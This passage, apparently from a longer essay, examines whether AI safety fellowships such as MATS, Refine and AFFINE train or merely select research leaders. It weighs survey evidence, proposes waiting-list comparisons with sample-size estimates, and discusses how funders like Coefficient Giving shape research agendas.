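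These are the best signs that MATS has helped to produce research leaders, and founders should know how their own organizations began. But MATS may have helped them meet cofounders or raise money without making them any better at choosing problems. Founders who would have succeeded anyway also have little reason to say so.

### Whether MATS trains good researchers or finds them

In 2026, an evaluation specialist examined 17 AI safety training programs, including MATS, and found that none had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants or any other group. She argued that the programs' figures might mostly reflect whom they admit. In the survey with the 46 percent response rate, 30 percent of alumni said they would have attended MATS without a stipend. People that determined might well have entered the field without MATS.

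This objection to the employment figures is strong, because MATS offered places to fewer than 6 percent of applicants to cohort 10.0, and many of the people it chose would probably have found good jobs anyway. The point about stipends is weaker, because someone willing to work unpaid may still have nobody to teach her.

Kidd replied that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, so it deliberately picks the strongest applicants, who would presumably go elsewhere if they had a better offer. He also said Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety work, had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but had not published the results. He supports independent evaluation in principle but doubts enough people understand the field well enough to do it.

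Speeding people up is a good aim, but showing that MATS does this also requires a comparison. MATS can only know that it saves a fellow a year if it knows how long similar people take without it. The unpublished investigations may be excellent, but outsiders can't check them.

Critics also suggested admitting some strong applicants by lottery. Kidd objected that transformative AI may be only a few years away, so a weaker cohort could be a serious loss, and that the best results take 6 to 18 months to appear. Mentors volunteer their time and insist on choosing their own fellows. These are reasonable objections to a lottery, but they don't apply to looking up what happened to applicants MATS has already rejected.

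### Comparing the last people in with the first people out

MATS could compare applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed, as researchers have done with early-career grants. This would avoid comparing fellows with applicants who were never close to getting in, and MATS wouldn't have to turn anyone away for the study.

The application score is the wrong cutoff for a study comparing applicants on either side of it, because it only determines, imperfectly, who reaches the mentors. According to MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, 31 percent of empirical applicants in the middle fifth of scores reached the mentors, and 58 percent in the next fifth. Mentors ranked 3 and 8 percent of them, respectively. Suppose scoring above the cutoff raises an applicant's chance of a place by 5 percentage points, and a place raises her chance of a job in AI safety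 by 20. Scoring above the cutoff would then raise her chance of a job by only 1 point, and a study would need about 39,000 people on each side to detect the difference.

MATS should instead compare the last people to get an offer with those on the waiting list, which held 63 people for cohort 10.0. The table uses invented success rates to show how many people this comparison would need for an 80% chance of detecting an effect.

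| Outcome | Near misses | Fellows | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works full-time on AI safety | 50% | 70% | 90 |
| Works full-time on AI safety | 50% | 60% | 385 |
| Sets a group's research agenda | 2% | 4% | 1,140 |

With 63 people on each waiting list, MATS could detect the first effect in two cohorts and the second in about six. The third would take 18 cohorts, or six years at the current rate of three a year, even though it would be a doubling of the number of people who set agendas.

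These are minimum figures. If fellows were still somewhat stronger than the people on the waiting list, the analysis would have to separate the program's effect from the effect of being stronger, which typically requires three to four times as many people. Applicants who narrowly miss a place may also get in later. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 567 applicants to cohort 10.0, about a quarter, had applied before. Others may join a similar fellowship, in which case the comparison would measure the benefit of MATS over the next-best program. Combining data from several programs would increase the number of people in the analysis.

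The comparison would also apply only to borderline applicants. If two or three exceptional people produce most of a cohort's impact, MATS could help them greatly but hardly help the last person admitted. But exceptional people are also the most likely to succeed without it.

MATS could get an answer about research taste much sooner by measuring taste directly than by waiting for careers to develop. It could give a new version of its taste test to fellows and people on the waiting list a year after they applied. Detecting an improvement of 0.3 standard deviations would take about 175 people in each group, or three cohorts. MATS should also start asking mentors to rate their fellows' choices of problem, to check whether people who do well on the test choose better research.

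## What alignment funders and program leaders report

No one has yet run comparisons like these, so much of the evidence about research leaders in alignment comes from the people who fund, hire and train them. Their testimony can show what they look for and what they have tried, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a program worked, because there is no comparison group. Many of them also know one another and read the same posts, so thirty matching opinions may be based on far fewer than thirty independent observations.

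### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

MATS has twice interviewed people across the field about whom they want to hire. In early 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues held 31 anonymous interviews with senior researchers, heads of organizations, funders and others, and described three types of researcher. Connectors create research directions and choose experiments according to their own theories of the problem. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to decide what to try next. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most useful for managing people and projects.

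The types are less distinct than their names suggest. Yams and colleagues class Nanda and Olah as Iterators, although Olah bet on a research direction that most of his field was neglecting. They also write that researchers' abilities tend to converge with experience, and that experienced Iterators often suit jobs meant for Connectors. This implies that some people learn to set a direction by running many experiments, which supports the view that judgment is mostly learned. But nobody has counted how many people learn this way, and yams and colleagues expect that some Iterators will never lead a team.

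Amplifiers are easier to find outside the field. In 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, Ryan Kidd of MATS describes a shortage of research managers, who need some familiarity with AI safety but often don't need to be great researchers. Project managers and executive coaches can do the job well. An organization could therefore divide a PI's work between someone who chooses the problems and someone who looks after the staff, instead of training one person to do both. Some decisions would still require knowing both the research and the people, such as which project should lose its best researcher.

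Several employers told yams and colleagues that people with strong vision and taste seemed worse at compromise. This fits Feist's finding that creative scientists tend to be more hostile than others. But employers rarely consider anyone who has poor taste and is also hard to work with. So taste and cooperation could seem to conflict among the people they do consider, even if the two are unrelated in general.

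### What changed between 2024 and 2025

Yams and colleagues found no formula for producing or identifying Connectors. They also wrote that in a ten-week program, identification "does a lot of the heavy lifting". MATS was therefore relying mostly on selection, but Connectors, the people who set agendas, were the hardest to select. It decided to favor Iterators, who are easier to identify, train and place in jobs. For Connectors, it would try to be more like a residency than a bootcamp, with regular contact with other researchers and less emphasis on short-term output.

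In late 2025, John Teichman conducted the 23 interviews for MATS Research mentioned earlier. The table compares the two rounds.

| | Early 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 31 | 23 |
| Most wanted at the time | Iterators, plus Amplifiers at growing organizations | Iterators, with growing demand for Amplifiers |
| Demand for Connectors | Few organizations wanted one | Most technical organizations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years |
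| Best way to judge a candidate | For Connectors, weeks of conversation with several experts | Having worked with the candidate, or the word of a trusted colleague who has |

The field could have been short of Connectors in 2024 even though organizations wanted few of them. Many small organizations exist to pursue one founder's idea and have little use for a second founder. One reader of the 2024 report compared asking them how many Connectors they need to asking a company how many CEOs it wants. Many of the people interviewed said they wanted about 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers, and one or two Connectors. At that ratio, a MATS cohort of 120 would need only two to four Connectors, so a program could meet the demand even if almost none of the participants who hoped to set an agenda learned to do so.

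Teichman calls research taste perhaps the "most essential and elusive skill to cultivate". The people he interviewed said that three-month fellowship projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. This helps explain why many organizations prefer to hire people who have already worked with someone the organization trusts. His interviewees also wanted mentors to write standardized evaluations covering taste and independence, which MATS's current ratings do not measure separately.

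Some employers instead suggested shortening trials to four weeks so they could assess four or five times as many people. This could work even if the shorter trial is less accurate. Suppose an employer has 20 jobs and can watch either 200 people for three months or 900 people for four weeks. If the longer trial has a validity of 0.4, the shorter one will produce equally good hires, on average, at a validity of about 0.3, because the employer can be much choosier. Four weeks may well be enough to judge execution speed, but the shorter trial would probably lose much more accuracy in judging independence, for which even three months often seems too short.

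The expectation that Connectors will become more valuable rests on a forecast that AI will take over much of the Iterators' work. MATS has not formally checked how well its 2024 report held up, and the forecasts of future needs in that report differed. If the new forecast is right, junior researchers who hand their experiments to AI agents could see many more results each month and develop taste faster. But Teichman's interviewees reported that junior engineers often accept AI-written code uncritically, and a junior researcher who accepts AI-run experiments the same way may learn very little from them.

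### Refine and its score of 0 out of 5

One program, Refine, tried to produce Connectors. Adam Shimi ran it in 2022 at Conjecture, a London AI alignment company, with money from the Long-Term Future Fund. He wanted researchers with "their own radically different agendas".

In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), Shimi argued that programs like MATS make it harder for students to imagine very different approaches, because a student who learns the field from one established researcher also absorbs that researcher's way of seeing the problem. Refine therefore gave its participants a generalist mentor, Shimi himself, who would criticize any idea without steering them toward his own agenda.

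Shimi chose five people, looking first for resourcefulness, then for unusual ideas, and last for an understanding of alignment. They spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how researchers might make progress on alignment. For the next ten weeks, each person proposed ideas, discussed the ideas' assumptions and weaknesses with him, and either developed each idea further or wrote it up and moved on. This gave them far more practice at choosing problems than most doctoral students get in three months.

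Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* gives the results a few weeks after the program ended. Two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, but these were not radically different from existing approaches. A third was still working out an idea, a fourth had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and a fifth felt unready to work on alignment directly. Shimi scored the program 0 out of 5 when he judged it only by his original aim.

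He thought three things had gone wrong:

- He had advertised mostly to people already close to the AI safety community, so he was never likely to attract a linguist or a sociologist.
- Independent work right after the program required people who wanted to start immediately, could tolerate its hardships, generated their own ideas, and corrected their mistakes. Each participant needed to improve in at least one of these.
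- The program should have included more explicit exercises, a survey of the field, and an early effort to find holes in existing models of alignment.

The first two problems are about selection and the third is about training. With five participants and no comparison group, Shimi could not tell which mattered most. If he had fixed all three in a second cohort and it had succeeded, he still wouldn't have known which fix mattered most.

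Others have objected that his standard was too harsh, because even an excellent program would rarely produce a completely new direction, and three months is very little time to develop one. A good program could easily score zero by this standard. If each participant had a 10 percent chance of developing a radically different agenda, which would be a very good rate, a group of five would produce none 59 percent of the time. At a 20 percent chance, this would still happen a third of the time. A score of 0 out of 5 is good evidence only against success rates above about 45 percent.

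Refine showed that participants' enthusiasm is a poor measure of this kind of success. All five said they would highly recommend the program and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done, but Shimi, its organizer, reported that he had missed his target completely. The participants may still have been right, since Shimi and several established researchers thought they had come to understand the alignment problem deeply.

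Shimi did not run a second cohort. He had come to doubt the goal of creating new researchers, because it leaves them to work out how to solve alignment, and he preferred to work on that question directly.

### AFFINE's month of thinking without output

AFFINE, a newer program with a similar aim, brought thirty participants to a Czech chateau for a month in spring 2026 to study the foundations of the alignment problem. Its organizers think that the field lacks the right concepts and that funders and short fellowships push newcomers toward problems they can finish in a few months.

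AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), the proposal for the seminar and a possible year-long fellowship, warned donors that the project would very likely end without any clearly promising research. This expectation is more realistic than Refine's, but it makes failure harder to recognize. If whether participants produce good research is weak evidence of success or failure, an organizer needs another sign that they are learning to ask better questions.

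Like Refine, AFFINE avoided pairing each participant with one mentor, because good mentors are scarce and the organizers thought that following one discourages people from setting their own direction. Participants used an app to offer each other explanations of topics, while about twenty mentors gave talks and individual advice. Participants who have to explain an idea will often discover quickly that they don't understand it. Explaining can therefore test whether they have understood an existing argument, but not whether a new direction is worth pursuing.

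AFFINE's organizers found it hard to stop people from trying to impress them. According to *AFFINE a retrospective*, participants did not believe that their output would go unjudged, and kept trying to work out what the organizers secretly wanted. One participant recalls that halfway through, the organizers called everyone together and told them to stop focusing on visible results. People who have spent years earning grades and publications may need time to get used to choosing a question that offers neither, which would help explain why it is hard to tell in a short program who can do so.

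According to its retrospective, AFFINE cannot measure whether it achieved its main aim of helping participants think freely. Participants rated the seminar 8.6 out of 10 for its effect on their understanding of alignment and 9.1 for how strongly they would recommend it. In light of Refine, these ratings should not count for much.

AFFINE could get better evidence with little effort. Each participant could write one page before the next seminar and another after it on which problem they would work on and why. Outside researchers would then rate the pages in random order, without knowing which were written first. With thirty people, this could detect only a fairly large improvement, and raters would disagree a lot, but it would measure the choice of problem instead of how participants felt about the month.

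Supporters of the project disagreed about what it could teach. Johannes Mayer, who has tried to train alignment researchers himself, objected that the proposal had no model of the skills involved. His own students had tended to avoid the hard problem by switching to a more manageable one or studying linear algebra, where the path is clear. Mateusz Bagiński, who leads AFFINE, replied that he would try to teach these skills but did not expect most people to acquire them. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who spent about seven years on alignment at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that learning to approach the problem probably takes several years and that the month might be partly wasted without a longer fellowship afterward.

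Richard Ngo was more worried about selection. He thought looking for "decent team players", as the organizers did, was a bad way to find amazing scientists because it might exclude some of the most interesting candidates. The organizers replied that they wanted to exclude only people so disruptive or closed-minded that they prevented good conversation.

AFFINE planned to choose about ten of the participants for the year-long fellowship, so the month-long seminar would also have served as a selection test. The organizers have since sought money for next steps, including a second seminar in January. They also plan to study earlier attempts to teach the same skills, such as a MATS track led by the researcher John Wentworth.

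### Coefficient Giving's surveys of career influences

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has asked far more people what helped them. In Multiplier's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Asya Bergal, who funds such programs at Coefficient Giving, describes the organization's 2020 and 2023 surveys. They covered people who were already working on global catastrophic risks, including those from AI, or seemed likely to do so.

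In 2023, 60 percent of respondents named a program or organization that Bergal's team funded among the four most important influences on their careers. They did so without a list to choose from. Bergal warns that her team found some respondents through the organizations it was assessing, and that people may have thought of those organizations because their funder was asking. The effect could be considerable. If a third of respondents came from such organizations and 90 percent of them named one, the figure for everyone else would be 45 percent. (Both of those numbers are invented.)

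The larger problem is that the question was about careers, not research judgment. A student who joined a university group and went into AI safety instead of finance could truthfully name the group as a major influence, even if it taught her nothing about choosing research problems. She might not think of the supervisor who taught her to choose them if he had nothing to do with her change of field.

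The answers fit this interpretation. Of 329 respondents, 82 named a university group and 66 named 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. Only 6 named MATS, and 7 named the technical bootcamps run by Redwood Research. The survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS had barely begun, so the low count for MATS does not show that it taught people little. But most of the programs behind the 60 percent specialized in getting people interested and introducing them to one another.

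The 2020 survey is even less informative about talent. Open Philanthropy asked people what had raised their expected positive impact above that of peers with "roughly your skills and abilities". Respondents who followed the instructions left out any abilities they shared with those peers, so their answers cannot show how much ability matters compared with training.

The survey respondents were also an unusual group. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* describes an invitation-only survey of about 200 people, most of whom Open Philanthropy or its advisers already considered promising. Open Philanthropy reports that 61 percent had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities and 39 percent had a doctorate or were working toward one. Rose acknowledges that the data come mainly from success stories and include very little about people who started on the same path and left it.

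One result does resemble the evidence on mentors. On a measure that counted only the largest influences, specific people received about 30 percent of the credit and organizations about 40 percent. A few individuals seemed to matter as much as whole organizations. Their influence could have come from teaching someone to do research, but it could also have come from an introduction or some encouragement at the right moment.

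One of Bergal's newer testimonials is directly about setting a research agenda. Marius Hobbhahn told her that MATS gave him time to develop his agenda, run experiments, and find colleagues to start Apollo Research with. An earlier personal grant had made working on AI safety feel like a responsible choice, and he already had a lot of technical knowledge from his doctoral work in machine learning. He credits time, money and contacts more than instruction. This resembles the finding that HHMI investigators chose bolder projects once their funder tolerated failure. Bergal says she chose the testimonials partly for effect, and they leave out people who had the same help but developed no agenda.

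Multiplier also quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who thinks Redwood and MATS represent two philosophies of how to increase safety research. He considers MATS "at the very least competitive" and says its success discredited a rule of thumb that would have advised against working on it early. His praise is more convincing than praise from MATS itself, although Redwood's researchers mentor MATS fellows. But he was praising the amount of good research MATS had helped produce, and MATS could have done that without producing many people who choose their own research direction.

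Some people doubt there is time to train newcomers. In the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, one commenter guessed that about half of those who start studying AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems' research ability. Bergal answered a similar worry by saying that many people do useful work within a year of getting involved. But people can usually do useful work long before they can lead research, so a funder who expects AI to be able to do most research within a few years has more reason to look for existing leaders than to train new ones.

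### When the funder chooses the problem

Coefficient Giving, which expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026, also reduces the need for researchers to set agendas by setting some itself. In a post that year, it wrote that it funds applications, often after reshaping them, and renews successful grants. Increasingly, its staff also identify something the field lacks, outline a project to provide it, and recruit a founder. Many important gaps had attracted no good applications, so the staff had closed an open call for proposals to make time for this work.

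Its grantmakers also pitch research agendas to promising researchers and encourage applicants to aim higher. For example, Jason Gross asked for $10,000 for computing power. After several conversations with a grantmaker, he and Rajashree Agrawal received $1 million for a more ambitious project, and they went on to found Theorem, a company that works on proving software correct. They say they would have been very unlikely to set such large goals without the grant. The grant may have let them use judgment they already had, rather than improving it.

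A founder recruited for an outlined project still decides whom to hire, which experiments to run, and when to give up. But she gets less practice at choosing the problem, the part of research leadership people find hardest to learn. This could prolong a shortage of agenda-setters. However, a founder who argues with a well-informed grantmaker about why one gap matters more than another gets much the same feedback that a mentor's ratings provide in Olah's exercise.

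Grantmakers may have a better chance to learn from outcomes than a PI who starts only a few projects a year. Coefficient Giving, for example, has made hundreds of AI grants since 2015. But its grants differ greatly, it seldom learns what rejected projects would have achieved, and a grant's effects can take years to appear. One critic of the post thought Coefficient Giving's early grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight.

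Other funders leave more of the choice to applicants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund appoints temporary grantmakers who spend a month or two investigating applications, then support organizations that seem good and short of money. One of these grantmakers asked why Coefficient Giving was so short of staff when several good organizations could easily use another $10 million. Coefficient Giving replied that some of those organizations might fall below its standard for additional funding or be waiting for review. It added that finding gaps and recruiting founders takes much more time and knowledge than judging applications. The underlying disagreement is about whether researchers will propose the most important projects on their own.

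Funders also disagree about how much novelty to pay for. Funders of independent researchers in 2024 told yams and colleagues that they had plenty of talented applicants but preferred proposals in a few established directions to many speculative new agendas. The Long-Term Future Fund, by contrast, paid for Refine, and a private donor paid for AFFINE's seminar. If most money goes to established directions, sensible junior researchers will propose work in them even if they have better ideas of their own. A lack of new agendas is therefore weak evidence that few people can produce them.

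Coefficient Giving also needs this judgment in its own staff. It says several of its grantmakers joined straight from undergraduate or graduate study, and within 18 months all of them had directed large sums and contributed to their team's strategy. A reader replied that these grantmakers had all attended Harvard or Oxford. If they chose well, talented people may be able to learn to judge research directions without long research careers, at least alongside experienced colleagues. But the sums they directed show how much their employer trusted them, and it will take years to find out whether they chose the right projects.
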